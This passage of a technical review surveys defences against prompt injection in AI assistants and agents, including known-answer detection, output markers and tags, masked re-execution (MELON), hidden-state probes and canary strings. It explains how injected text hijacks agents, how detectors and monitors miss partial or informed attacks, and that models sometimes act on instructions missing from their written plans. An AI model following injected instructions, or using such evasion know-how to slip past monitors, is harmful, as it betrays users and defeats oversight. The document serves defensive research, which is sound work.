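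The results for agents and assistants show the opposite weakness. On AgentDojo, DataSentinel raised almost no false alarms but missed about half of the injections. *PromptSleuth* attributes this to fine-tuning that does not carry over to unfamiliar material. It also reports a 67% miss rate on its own, broader benchmark. That figure is doubtful because the reported miss rates for the benchmark's three difficulty levels are 0%, 55% and 28%, and the combined rate cannot be higher than the highest of them.

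The test in *PVDetector* is less directly relevant because it uses DataSentinel to screen messages from users, whereas DataSentinel is meant for data from outside sources. A request for a recipe is an instruction, so the false alarms for the recipe assistant illustrate the problem with harmless instructions that Liu and colleagues acknowledged. But users of the other two assistants also sent requests, and there DataSentinel flagged none of the harmless ones and missed many of the attacks. The detection model evidently responds to the subject or style of a message as well as to whether it contains an instruction.

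Retraining a detector on the kind of texts it will read might recover some of the lost accuracy, and three hours of training would not be a serious obstacle. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a study of detectors for agents, recommends choosing a detector trained on similar inputs and finds that a text's format alone can change the false positive rate. Its results also show how much a detector's apparent accuracy can depend on the test. Both versions of Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, flagged almost no clean texts on the study's two agent benchmarks and caught more than half of the injections on each, but in *LongPIBench*, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of the clean synthetic documents.

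### Larger and newer models

Detection is still needed with newer working models. In *LongPIBench*, the default attack succeeded in 61% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6, averaged over the four kinds of synthetic document. Without an attack, the model produced the attacker's preferred result 8% of the time.

The reviewers who accepted the DataSentinel paper for a security conference cautioned that the defence might work less well as models get better at following instructions, because attackers might find it easier to make a capable model both return the key and carry out the injected task.

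A defender can partly avoid this by keeping a small detection model when replacing the working model with a stronger one. The results at a model size of one billion parameters suggest that a detector does not need to be large to repeat a key or lose it. But those results come from short texts, and a small model may be unable to follow an instruction that a stronger working model would follow.

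## Hidden tasks and markers inside the working model's own output

A separate detection model may react differently from the model it protects. Some designs avoid this problem by giving the working model a second task to complete in the same reply as the user's task. For example, the model may have to include a marker or label each answer with the instruction it belongs to. Software checks the reply and removes the extra text before the user sees it.

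### A marker in every reply

The simplest version puts the secret key from known-answer detection in the operator's prompt and instructs the model to include it in every reply. Software removes the key before the reply is delivered, or raises an alarm if the key is missing. *Vigil*, an open-source program that scans prompts and responses, similarly adds a random string (16 characters by default) to the prompt and can instruct the model to include it in each response. The documentation calls the string a canary, but in this mode it is a secret key. It lists "goal hijacking" as one use but gives no error rates. It also describes the program as experimental and says a tool for evaluating it is "coming soon".

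As in known-answer detection, the key can appear alongside the output of an injected task when the override is partial and the model does both its original task and the injected one. If the assistant summarises the tomato page, adds the poem and ends with the key, the software delivers the whole output, including the poem.

Partial overrides can be common. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, tested an undefended agent on AgentDojo, the benchmark for agents that use tools. The agent ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Under an attack that an algorithm had optimised, it completed the user's task in 69.3% of cases and the injected task in 62.4%. If both rates cover the same cases, the share in which it did both was at least

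0.693 + 0.624 − 1 = 0.317

or nearly a third. Under another attack, in which a second language model kept rewriting the injection, the same calculation gives at least 19%. For the remaining two attacks the rates add up to less than one, so they set no minimum. The agent carried no marker, so these figures don't show how often a marker would have survived. But a model that still finishes the user's task has not lost its original instructions, and it may well keep the marker too.

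### One request with labelled answers

A more informative design has the model label each part of its reply with the instruction it answers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, got the idea from successful attacks, in which models sometimes wrote that they were turning to a second instruction before carrying it out. Their defence lets the model answer injected instructions and then discards those answers, whereas most defences try to stop the model from following them.

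For the request to summarise the tomato page, the process would be as follows:

1. The software puts the user's instruction on a line of its own, with the tag "[L 1]". It splits the web page into lines of at most 32 words and tags them from "[L 2]" onwards.
2. The system prompt tells the model to find the instructions in its input. For each one, the model must write the tag of the line, repeat the instruction, answer it and add an end marker. Two worked examples demonstrate the format.
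3. The model writes "[L 1]", repeats the request for a summary and summarises the page. If the sentence about the poem is on line 9, the model may then write "[L 9]", repeat that sentence and produce a poem.
4. The software divides the reply at the tags and keeps only the part labelled "[L 1]". It removes the tag and the repeated instruction, and the user receives the summary.

The software relies on the tag because models often paraphrase an instruction when they repeat it, which makes the wording hard to match.

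The table compares this design with a marker in every reply.

| What the model does | Software that checks for a marker | Software that filters by tag |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the page and ignores the line about the poem | Delivers the summary | Delivers the summary |
| Writes the summary and the poem, with correct labels | Delivers both | Delivers only the summary |
| Writes only the poem, without the marker or the user's tag | Raises an alarm | Delivers nothing |
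| Summarises the page but forgets the marker or tag | Raises a false alarm | Discards the summary |
| Writes the poem and adds the marker or the user's tag | Delivers the poem | Delivers the poem |

The second row gives the main reason to prefer tags. A marker applies to the reply as a whole, whereas a tag links a piece of text to an instruction whose source the software can identify. The software can therefore undo a partial override and still give the user an answer, which a detector that blocks the whole page cannot do. The last row gives the main weakness, which is that the model assigns the tags and the software cannot independently check them.

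With an agent, which acts while it runs, the software would have to read the label on each proposed action before executing it.

### How well labelling has worked

An earlier system, *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), generates five new random tags for every query. Two enclose the user's instruction and the untrusted text in the prompt. In the output, the other three enclose the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to anything else. The software extracts the answer to the user and drops the rest. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as extending to the output a method defenders already used on the input, marking the boundary between what has authority and what does not.

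Both teams tested the same five standard ways of wording an injection, and Wang and colleagues added attacks designed with knowledge of their defence. The table shows attack success rates, but the teams used different questions and injected tasks, so one system's rates are not directly comparable with the other's.

| System and working model | No defence, standard attacks | With the defence, standard attacks | With the defence, attack designed for it |
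|---|---|---|---|
| FATH, Llama 3 8B | 51–98% | 0–10% | 26–34% |
| FATH, GPT-3.5 | 30–87% | 0–2% | 0% |
| Referencing, Llama 3 8B | 54–87% | 0.2–1.6% | Not tested |
| Referencing, Qwen2 7B | 71–97% | 1.4–4.0% | Not tested |
| Referencing, GPT-4.1 | 29–98% | 0.4–1.9% | Not tested |

Both systems did well against standard attacks with every model in the table. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came only from breaking up the injected instructions. When they split the text into lines but left out the rest of the defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 31% to 90% of the time, so splitting alone did not explain the benefit. Injections optimised by an algorithm against two of the smaller models succeeded in 4% to 9% of attempts.

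The untested cells matter because Chen and colleagues assume that attackers know nothing about the defence. They concede that an attacker who learned a fixed tag could get the model to put it on the wrong answer. To prevent this, they pick the user's tag at random for each request. With random tags, attacks succeeded at most 0.56% of the time on three models, but these were the same standard attacks as before. The result shows that changing the tags does not weaken the defence, but not how much it helps against someone who knows the scheme.

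In tests by Wang and colleagues, an attacker who knew the design but not the random tags still succeeded in about three attempts in ten on Llama 3. Unpredictable tags stop an attacker from copying the right one into a web page, but the model has the right tag in its prompt and can still put the wrong answer under it.

A further experiment with GPT-3.5 suggests that the secrecy of the tags mattered less to FATH than the policy that makes the model sort its answers. The informed attacker succeeded in 6% to 18% of attempts without the random tags, 34% to 56% without the policy, and none with both in place.

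FATH also reduced attack success to zero on InjecAgent, a benchmark in which injected text tries to make an agent take harmful actions, such as unauthorised payments. This held for both models and against the informed attacker. However, both models are now old, and the agents never used real tools because the experimenters supplied the tool results.

### What the tags do not authenticate

Wang and colleagues describe FATH as an authentication system and generate its tags with HMAC. This standard method normally computes a short code from a message and a secret, so that anyone who alters the message without knowing the secret makes the code invalid. FATH uses HMAC only to generate unpredictable tags. The tags do not depend on what the model writes between them, so they are equally valid around a summary or a poem.

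*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a stricter use of the same method. A token that permits an action lists the action, its scope, and the token's issuer and expiry time, and includes a code computed from all these fields. Software outside the model rejects the action if the code is missing or invalid. Text on a web page may persuade the model to attempt a different action, but that text can't supply a valid code for the new action. This protects better than a copied tag, but it establishes only that someone permitted the action. The model may still use a permitted action for the wrong purpose.

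### The claim about latent objectives

Some writers claim that a hidden task can test more than whether a model follows one instruction. In *What are Secret Knowledge Defenses?*, an article on the website of the security company NeuralTrust, Pignati (2025) proposes hiding a "latent objective" in the prompt, such as preserving a string or keeping to a certain pattern of reasoning. Software then monitors whether the model is "still loyal to its hidden instructions". Pignati argues that harmless messages should not disturb a hidden task unrelated to the user's request, so if the model abandons the task, its effective objective may have changed, even if its answer looks normal.

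A hidden task of this kind is another instruction in the prompt. Completing it shows only that the model followed that instruction, and the rest of the model's behaviour may still have changed. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare five kettles, and one shop's page contains an instruction to rank its own kettle first. The agent could write the comparison, preserve the hidden string and put that shop's kettle at the top, because the user's task, the hidden task and the injected task are compatible.

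The hidden task can also fail when nobody has interfered. In a long conversation, the model may stop following an instruction to include a marker that was given many thousands of words earlier, or the application may have cut the instruction to make room for newer messages. A user who asks for a one-word answer gives the model a legitimate reason to leave the marker out. The *Canary Token User Guide*, which documents a tool that plants markers in prompts, lists shortened responses, safety filters and changes by the model's provider among the possible reasons for a missing marker. These cases count against Pignati's assumption that a marker unrelated to the user's task will survive harmless use.

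Pignati outlines how an experimenter might test such a system but reports no results. No published measurements of a system that monitors a latent objective in this sense have been found, so the claim currently rests on vendors' descriptions. Pignati describes MELON as a working example that embeds secret markers in the model's reasoning. But the MELON that Zhu and colleagues published compares the actions an agent proposes in two runs, so its results are not evidence that hidden markers work.

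### Markers in written reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a defender could require the marker to appear there. The marker would then be outside the final answer, which is the output the defender wants to protect, so it would be evidence about the answer only if the reasoning reflects what drives the answer. A model might write a plan for the user's task that includes the marker, and then do something else.

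Kang and colleagues tested this assumption while developing IntentGuard, a defence that has the model list, in its reasoning, the instructions it intends to follow. Software compares the words of each listed instruction with the input to find its source. If the instruction came from untrusted text, the software either asks the user for confirmation or masks the passage and runs the model again. Like the tag systems, IntentGuard links behaviour to a particular instruction, but it has no secret. Kang and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the defence and the model.

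In tests with Qwen3-32B, IntentGuard cut the strongest attack's success rate from 72.3% to 9.2% on AgentDojo and from 100% to 8.5% on Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on websites. It raised no false alarms on harmless tasks.

The experimenters then compared the model's lists with what it did on AgentDojo under the strongest attack. The lists included both the users' instructions and the injected ones.

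| | Not on the model's list | On the model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Not carried out | 64.5% | 5.3% |
| Carried out | 10.9% | 19.3% |

Kang and colleagues call the list faithful for 83.8% of instructions, which is the sum of the top-left and bottom-right cells. Most of that figure consists of instructions that the model neither listed nor carried out. Among those it did carry out, the list left out

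10.9 ÷ (10.9 + 19.3) ≈ 36%

The model often acted on instructions that it did not include in its stated plan. Some of these were presumably the users' own instructions, which would be harmless.

About 30% of attacks succeeded when the model listed its instructions only at the start of its reasoning, just under 20% when it listed them only at the end, and under 10% when it did both. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to attacks that lead the model to change course partway through without saying so. A marker at the start of the reasoning would also miss these attacks, and a bare marker contains less information than a list because it names no instructions.

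### Costs of the extra duty

The second task can make the answer worse. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade answers to prompts without attacks on a scale from 1 to 10. With FATH, the average fell from 8.31 to 6.73 for Llama 3 and from 7.94 to 6.91 for GPT-3.5. These were the lowest scores among the five defences compared. Wang and colleagues call the decrease small and suggest that the software may cause it by removing the model's reasoning, which the grader might have rewarded.

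Chen and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance. Accuracy at judging the sentiment of a sentence fell by 1.5 percentage points on average, while accuracy at answering questions stayed the same or rose. Their measure only checks whether the correct answer appears somewhere in the reply, so it would miss a decline in the quality of the writing. Without the two worked examples, some models failed to keep to the format, and the software discarded their answers, including correct ones. FATH also requires developers to write its prompts largely by hand for each application.

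Markers are also difficult to use in the many applications that stream replies, displaying each word as the model produces it. If the marker comes at the end, the software has to hold back the whole reply until it is complete. A marker at the beginning permits streaming but shows only that the model was following the operator's instructions when it started. Chen and colleagues' format is a partial compromise because the tag comes before the answer. The software could start displaying text after the user's tag and stop at the end marker, but the user would first have to wait for the model to repeat the instruction. With FATH, the wait would be longer because the model writes its reasoning first.

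If another program reads the reply, a stray marker may make the reply unreadable to that program. A developer can avoid this by giving the marker its own field in the structured record that the program expects. But some software forces the model to fill in every field. If it also allows only the correct value in the marker field, the marker will appear even if the model's instructions have been overridden, so the check can't detect the override.

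Changing the marker for each session or request limits the damage if one leaks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, random tags did not reduce accuracy at answering questions. They are more likely to slow the system down. Many services save time by reusing work already done on the unchanged beginning of a prompt, and a new marker near the top means everything after it must be processed again. FATH's worked examples also contain the tags, so they change with every query.

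In long conversations, the model may copy an old marker instead of the current one if earlier replies stay in its input with their markers. If the software removes those markers, each earlier reply becomes an example of an answer without one, which may make the model more likely to omit the next marker.

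## Comparing runs and internal states

A marker gives the working model an extra task and can make its answers worse. Other checks don't alter the reply. They test whether the agent's next action depends on what its user asked, as it should. An injection that takes over the agent breaks this dependence. Zhu and colleagues' defence, MELON, checks for this by running the agent a second time without the user's request. Other detectors look for a related change in the model's internal state as it reads untrusted text.

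### The dependence as a formula

At each step, an agent's input consists of the user's task T, the agent's earlier actions H and the tool outputs O. The model then produces the next action, a. Zhu and colleagues observe that a successful injection makes the task and the earlier actions largely irrelevant:

P(a | T, H, O′) ≈ P(a | O′)

The left side is the probability of the action given the agent's whole input. The right side is its probability given only the tool outputs O′, which contain the injection. If the two are about equal, the action is conditionally independent of the user's task. In other words, someone who has seen the tool outputs can predict the action just as well without knowing what the user asked. In a clean run, the request makes a large difference:

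P(a | T, H, O) ≫ P(a | O)

For example, an agent that just reads a calendar has little reason to email the user's colleague Priya, and is likely to do so only if the user asks.

These probabilities are hard to compute, so MELON samples instead. It runs the model without the user's request and checks whether the same action appears.

### A calendar request, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up the room for the next meeting and email it to Priya. The agent reads the calendar. An outsider sent one of the invitations in it, and the description contains an instruction to email the user's itinerary to another address. MELON then does the following:

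1. In the original run, the model reads the request, its earlier actions and the calendar entries, and proposes a tool call. The software holds this call back.
2. In the masked run, the same model reads a neutral prompt in place of the request. The software leaves out the earlier actions and joins all the tool outputs into one text. The prompt asks the model to summarise this text, but to carry out any instructions in it first.
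3. The software stores any tool calls from the masked run in a cache, along with those from earlier masked runs.
4. An embedding model converts each proposed call and each cached call into a list of numbers, so that calls with similar meanings get similar lists. The software measures how closely the lists match.
5. If any pair scores above a threshold θ, which Zhu and colleagues set to 0.8, the software raises an alarm and ends the agent's run. Otherwise, it executes the proposed call.

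The measure in step 4 is cosine similarity. For a proposed call c, a cached call h and an embedding model φ, it is

sim(c, h) = φ(c) · φ(h) ÷ (|φ(c)| × |φ(h)|)

The table shows the main cases.

| Case | Original run proposes | Masked run proposes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | Email to Priya | Nothing | The email goes out |
| The agent follows the injection | Email to the outside address | Email to the outside address | Alarm |
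| The agent ignores the injection | Email to Priya | Email to the outside address | The email to Priya goes out |

A simpler detector would raise an alarm whenever the masked run made a tool call. Zhu and colleagues rejected this design because the injection sometimes fails, as in the last row, and stopping the agent then would only hurt the user. MELON therefore comes closer to detecting an override than known-answer detection, which flags a contaminated text whether or not the working model would follow it.

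MELON also detects partial overrides, which a marker in the reply may miss. If the agent emails Priya and then the outside address, the second call still matches one in the cache. The software checks each call before executing it, so it can raise the alarm before the email is sent.

The name is short for "masked re-execution and tool comparison". Pignati wrongly expands it to "monitoring via embedded latent objective nodes".

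### Why deleting the request is not enough

The simplest version of this idea would run the model with and without the user's request and compare the two replies at each step. Zhu and colleagues ran into three problems with this version and added a fix for each.

Without a task, the model may continue the pattern of earlier tool outputs by making up plausible tool calls. If the text is contaminated, these calls may differ from the injected one, so the detector misses the attack. If the text is clean, the made-up calls may happen to match what the user wanted, which causes a false alarm. The neutral prompt gives the model a task that rarely needs tools, and two worked examples show it what to do.

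The two runs may also reach the injected task at different steps. The original run may deal with Priya's email first, whereas the masked run has no other task and starts on the injected one at once. Comparing the two runs at the same step would then find no match. The cache solves this by keeping the masked run's calls so that they can be compared with later calls in the original run.

Two replies can make the same tool call but explain it in different words, which lowers their similarity. MELON therefore compares only the calls, and leaves out some of their details. For an email it compares the recipients but not the text, and for a payment it compares the recipient and the amount.

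Zhu and colleagues removed each addition in turn and tested the result on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o and the strongest of their four attacks. Utility is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent also avoids the injected task.

| Version | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MELON | 0.95% | 32.91% | 68.04% |
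| Request deleted, not replaced | 2.70% | 32.43% | 69.07% |
| No cache | 1.75% | 29.41% | 67.01% |
| Whole replies compared | 17.33% | 39.27% | 78.35% |

Comparing only the tool calls had by far the largest effect. Of 629 attacks, 109 succeeded when the software compared whole replies, but only six succeeded against the complete version. The cache prevented five attacks, so this test gives only weak evidence that the cache helps.

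The exact settings mattered little. The attack success rate stayed between 0.95% and 1.43% when the neutral prompt asked for a translation, a grammar check or a judgement of sentiment instead of a summary. It also hardly changed as the threshold varied between 0.5 and 0.9, which suggests that most pairs of calls were either nearly identical or clearly different. Pairs may be harder to separate in other applications. Zhu and colleagues caution that, with a low threshold, the method could confuse a payment to a friend with a payment to an attacker.

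### Results on AgentDojo

The benchmark has 97 user tasks in four simulated applications: banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. Zhu and colleagues combined these with injected tasks to get 629 cases and tried four handwritten attacks on each. They also tested MELON-Aug, which adds prompt repetition, a simple defence that repeats the user's request after every tool output. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

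| Model | Defence | Attack success rate | Utility under attack | Utility without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.06% | 69.08% | 80.41% |
| GPT-4o | MELON | 0.24% | 58.78% | 68.04% |
| GPT-4o | MELON-Aug | 0.32% | 68.72% | 76.29% |
| o3-mini | None | 15.78% | 46.50% | 57.73% |
| o3-mini | MELON | 0.95% | 36.29% | 50.52% |
| o3-mini | MELON-Aug | 0.56% | 37.28% | 55.67% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 28.50% | 54.65% | 74.88% |
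| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON | 1.27% | 46.30% | 63.92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MELON-Aug | 0.72% | 52.94% | 67.01% |

With GPT-4o, MELON-Aug reduced attack success to 0.32% and kept utility under attack at 68.72%, almost the same as with no defence. Prompt repetition accounts for much of this utility. On its own, it raised utility under attack to 77.86%, but 9.18% of attacks still succeeded. Adding MELON stopped nearly all of these attacks and lowered utility by about nine percentage points.

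Success rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. Three attacks succeeded against undefended GPT-4o less than 6% of the time, while the fourth succeeded 51% of the time. Under the fourth attack, MELON alone reduced utility from 54% to 33%. An alarm ends the whole run, so an agent that would have completed both the user's task and the injected one completes neither. MELON-Aug kept utility at 52%, probably because repeating the user's request made the agent less likely to follow the injection.

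Asking GPT-4o whether each tool output contained an injection was also effective at stopping attacks, which succeeded 1.27% of the time. But utility under attack fell to 20.83%, because this detector stopped the agent even when the agent would have ignored the injection.

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed across the three models, none of which had been designed to get past it. In 48 of them, the attack worked through the text of the agent's reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect these attacks, and it would also miss the poem about the sea. In ten other cases, the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run made a tool call to get it, so the calls did not match. In the remaining eight, the agent made up information or called a tool that did not exist.

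MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls, and therefore the cost for a developer who pays per call. The two runs can happen at the same time, which reduces the delay. Zhu and colleagues suggest saving money by reusing computation from the original run, but this usually isn't possible because the two prompts begin differently.

### When the user asks the agent to follow a document

On clean tasks with GPT-4o, MELON raised nine false alarms in 97 tasks, a rate of 9.28%. (A breakdown by application lists only eight.) According to Zhu and colleagues, in every case the user had asked the agent to follow instructions found elsewhere, such as paying a bill saved in a file or completing a to-do list on a web page. The masked run followed the same instructions because its neutral prompt told it to, so the tool calls matched.

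Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are not really errors, because the agent was about to follow instructions that nobody had checked. Anyone who can edit the to-do list can control the agent. This concern is reasonable, but the alarms are still incorrect, because the user wanted the bill paid and nobody had overridden the agent's instructions. Paying bills is also an ordinary use of a banking assistant, and if every bill raises an alarm, the user can't use the alarms to tell a forged bill from a real one.

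A well-behaved agent should pay a bill only if the user asks it to, so its action depends on the user's request. But the neutral prompt in the masked run also permits the model to act on the bill, which hides the dependence that MELON is meant to test. Ending the run is a harsh response here. Asking the user to confirm the recipient and amount would address the risk without preventing the payment.

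False alarms probably account for much, but not all, of the drop in utility on clean tasks. GPT-4o completed 78 of the 97 tasks without a defence and 66 with MELON. MELON's nine false alarms can explain at most nine of the twelve lost tasks, and chance variation between runs may explain the rest.

### What "provable" covers

The version that Zhu and colleagues published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the title *MELON: Provable Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks in AI Agents*. The proof is about a different detector from the one in the experiments. Instead of one masked run, it uses n masked runs with different neutral prompts, and it raises an alarm if their average similarity to the original run exceeds θ. Let μ_B be the expected similarity for a benign action and μ_V the expected similarity for an action that an injection caused. The proof then gives these limits:

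false positive rate ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ_B)²)

false negative rate ≤ exp(−2n(μ_V − θ)²)

The limits come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent measurements is far from its expected value. They shrink quickly as n grows. If μ_B is 0.3, μ_V is 0.7, θ is 0.5 and there are 100 masked runs, each limit is e⁻⁸, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. Zhu and colleagues give 1.8 × 10⁻⁴, which appears to be a miscalculation. With a single masked run, as in the experiments, the same values give a limit of 0.92, which is almost no guarantee.

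The proof also assumes that μ_B is below the threshold and μ_V is above it, but a defender facing a new injection would need to know whether that is true. If a text makes the original run misbehave but not the masked runs, μ_V is low for that text, and adding masked runs will not help. The runs also share a model and read the same tool outputs, so they may all fail at once. The proof therefore does not show that the low attack success rates measured on AgentDojo will hold for other attacks.

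### A change in the model's internal state

A detector that reads the model's internal state does not depend on a tool call, so it could also catch injections that affect only the text of a reply. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) aim to detect what they call "task drift", which occurs when outside text makes a model depart from the user's instructions, even if the new task is harmless. The paper was first titled *Are you still on track!?*, and its software is called TaskTracker.

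As a model reads, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, or hidden state. The state at the last token can reflect everything the model has read so far. TaskTracker uses it as follows:

1. It gives the model only the user's task and records the state h at the last token.
2. It gives the model the task together with the untrusted text and records the state again.
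3. It subtracts the first state from the second: Δ = h(task + text) − h(task).
4. It passes Δ to a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. A high score raises an alarm.

For the tomato page, the first state would reflect a request for a summary. If the page is clean, reading it should change the state as ordinary text does. The line about the poem should change it differently. Like MELON, this method plants no string, and it uses the user's task as its reference point.

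In both readings, a template asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, but the software records the state before the model writes anything. Abdelnabi and colleagues also tried reading the model's written answer, but the model often gave a vague or invented task. In a preliminary test on one model, probes on single layers worked just as well without the template.

The training examples paired a question or a general task, such as translation, with a paragraph from a question-answering dataset. The contaminated versions had a second, harmless task at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph. The test examples included harmful requests, programming tasks and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The full dataset has more than 500,000 examples.

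Abdelnabi and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen contaminated text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In each of six models, ranging from 3.8 billion to about 70 billion parameters, the best layer gave an AUC above 0.99. The first layer gave only 0.62 to 0.83, so most of the useful information appears as the model processes the text.

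A high AUC does not guarantee few false alarms. A detector can have an AUC of 0.99 even if it scores 1% of clean texts higher than every contaminated one. Any threshold low enough to catch an attack would then flag those clean texts too.

The probe did worse on unfamiliar material. On a private set of about 13,000 examples, which included long documents, code and several languages, its AUC was 0.934. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, a commercial classifier trained on similar data, scored 0.959, and Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.728. Retraining the probe on this kind of material raised its AUC to 0.989.

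### Instructions that the model notices

Harmless text often contains questions and instructions, which was a problem for known-answer detection. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested this by putting the same questions into clean and contaminated texts. In the clean texts, each question and its answer were part of the prose, while the contaminated texts told the model to answer the question. Probes on the first and eighth layers of a small model barely separated the two, with AUCs of 0.62 and 0.58, but from the sixteenth layer onwards the AUCs were about 0.99. The deeper layers therefore distinguish a question in the text from a request to the model.

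The user's prompt also affects the result. In another test, the model summarised 1,000 real conversations with ChatGPT, which naturally contained many instructions. The team used a second type of probe that measures the distance between the model's internal states before and after it reads a text. The distance averaged 0.55 for ordinary clean texts and 1.57 for contaminated ones. For the conversations, it was 1.15 when the prompt only described them as conversations, but 0.54 when the prompt strongly told the model to ignore any instructions in them. A probe can therefore reflect context that a classifier given only the text would miss.

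Abdelnabi and colleagues found similar distances for injections that the model carried out and injections that it ignored, so an alarm from the probe does not show that an override occurred. They see this as an advantage, since the probe does not have to predict whether an attack will succeed. But it also means that an alarm may stop a model that was going to ignore the injection anyway. MELON is better at avoiding these unnecessary alarms, though the probe can respond to injections that never lead to a tool call.

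Running a probe takes little compute, and TaskTracker's two extra readings do not require the model to generate text. But the defender needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a closed commercial model do not usually have. MELON needs only the model's outputs.

### Shortcuts in newer probes

Abdelnabi and colleagues could not say whether their probes had learned to recognise the meaning of the tasks or structural features, such as an instruction appearing in an unexpected place.

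*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) trained a linear probe for each layer of an agent's model. The probes used the state just before the agent begins its reply, without subtracting an earlier state, and reached AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 on new examples from AgentDojo. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, repeated this approach with six open models and found that a detector could score similarly without using the model at all.

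The standard test compares the moment when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same run. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath therefore built a classifier from seven numbers, four describing position in the conversation and three describing text length. Its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen during training and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. Li, Fan and Zhuang had already warned of this problem in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), after studying one model that acts on web pages.

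A fairer test compares each attack with the same point in a run without the injection, which Kale and Vishwanath call the attack's "clean twin". They also tested harmless notices in the same format as an injection, and harmless instructions to people, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They then trained new probes, adding clean twins and formatted notices to the harmless examples. The table shows the share of texts that each probe flagged at the default threshold, taking the median across the six models.

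| Text | Standard probe, familiar applications | New probe, familiar applications | Standard probe, new applications | New probe, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in an injection's format | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Injected task without its usual format | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

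The standard probes flagged most of the harmless texts, despite their excellent scores on the standard test. Training on the new examples removed most of these false alarms, but in unfamiliar applications the new probe also missed many more of the injections in the last row.

TaskTracker is less exposed to this problem because it compares the model's states before and after it reads a given text, at the same point in the conversation. Its tests also included longer documents to check that the probe was not just measuring length. Testing it on the formatted notices would still be useful because the experiment with naturally phrased questions did not include text that looks like an injection but asks for nothing harmful.

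### Probes as a first filter

An imperfect probe may still be useful if it only selects texts for closer checking. Kale and Vishwanath report that Anthropic runs prompt-injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products. In the setup they study, the probe screens every tool output and sends suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a second language model. A false alarm then leads to an extra check and does not block the text.

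One estimate assumes a million tool outputs, 1% of which contain an attack. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe would trigger 315,000 extra checks and the new one 74,000. At one second per check, that is about 88 hours of checking for the standard probe and 21 hours for the new one.

A stricter threshold narrows the gap. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, both probes needed about the same number of checks in familiar applications. The new probe caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 79% for the standard one. Most of this improvement came from a better way of fitting the classifier, which caught 91% even with the old training examples. In new applications, the two probes caught 82% and 80%. If the developers instead set the threshold using the new application's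 own traffic, the standard probe caught more attacks, 87% compared with 74%.

It is also unclear how much a defender gains by looking inside the model. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on the words of the latest tool output, using the same improved examples. It distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. In new applications, the classifier caught 87% of successful attacks when its threshold was set on the application's own traffic, but only 38% when the threshold was set on the training applications. The probe caught 82% in the second case. This is the better argument for using internal states, because a developer may have to set a threshold before a new application has any traffic.

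The choice of internal signal also affects what a detector finds. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026), a paper from the security company Operant AI, compared five methods on two open models. Methods trained to recognise injections or attack-related ideas were generally better at separating failed injections from harmless text. Methods that measured a shift in the model's attention, or its confusion about who was speaking, were better at separating successful ones. The second group is closer to detecting an override, although the results could depend strongly on the wording of the prompt template.

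Injections may work partly because models confuse who is speaking. Schneier on Security's *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026) describes research in which models learned to recognise each role, such as the user's, by its typical style as well as its tags. The researchers conclude that the model's internal representations do not preserve the boundaries between roles. If so, the model may represent an injection written in a user's style as a user's request, and a probe that measures this confusion would measure one cause of an override.

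## Canaries and decoy records that must stay silent

The previous checks detect signs that a text has steered the model, while a canary in the strict sense detects the disclosure of private text. The defender plants a unique string in text that should stay private, such as a system prompt, a store of documents or a set of credentials. The string triggers an alarm if it appears in an answer, in a tool call or in the outside world. No ordinary task calls for the string, so a copy in the wrong place is unlikely to have an innocent explanation. The canary misses overrides that disclose nothing, such as an injected instruction that makes an agent delete a file or pay a stranger.

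### A canary in the system prompt

In a prompt leak, a user gets the model to output its system prompt. The leaked prompt may let a competitor copy the application or help an attacker plan the next step. Vigil has one mode that requires a string to appear in every reply and another that detects leaks. The second mode places a random string at the start of the system prompt and raises an alarm if a reply contains it. Rebuff, another open-source tool, does the same with a shorter string.

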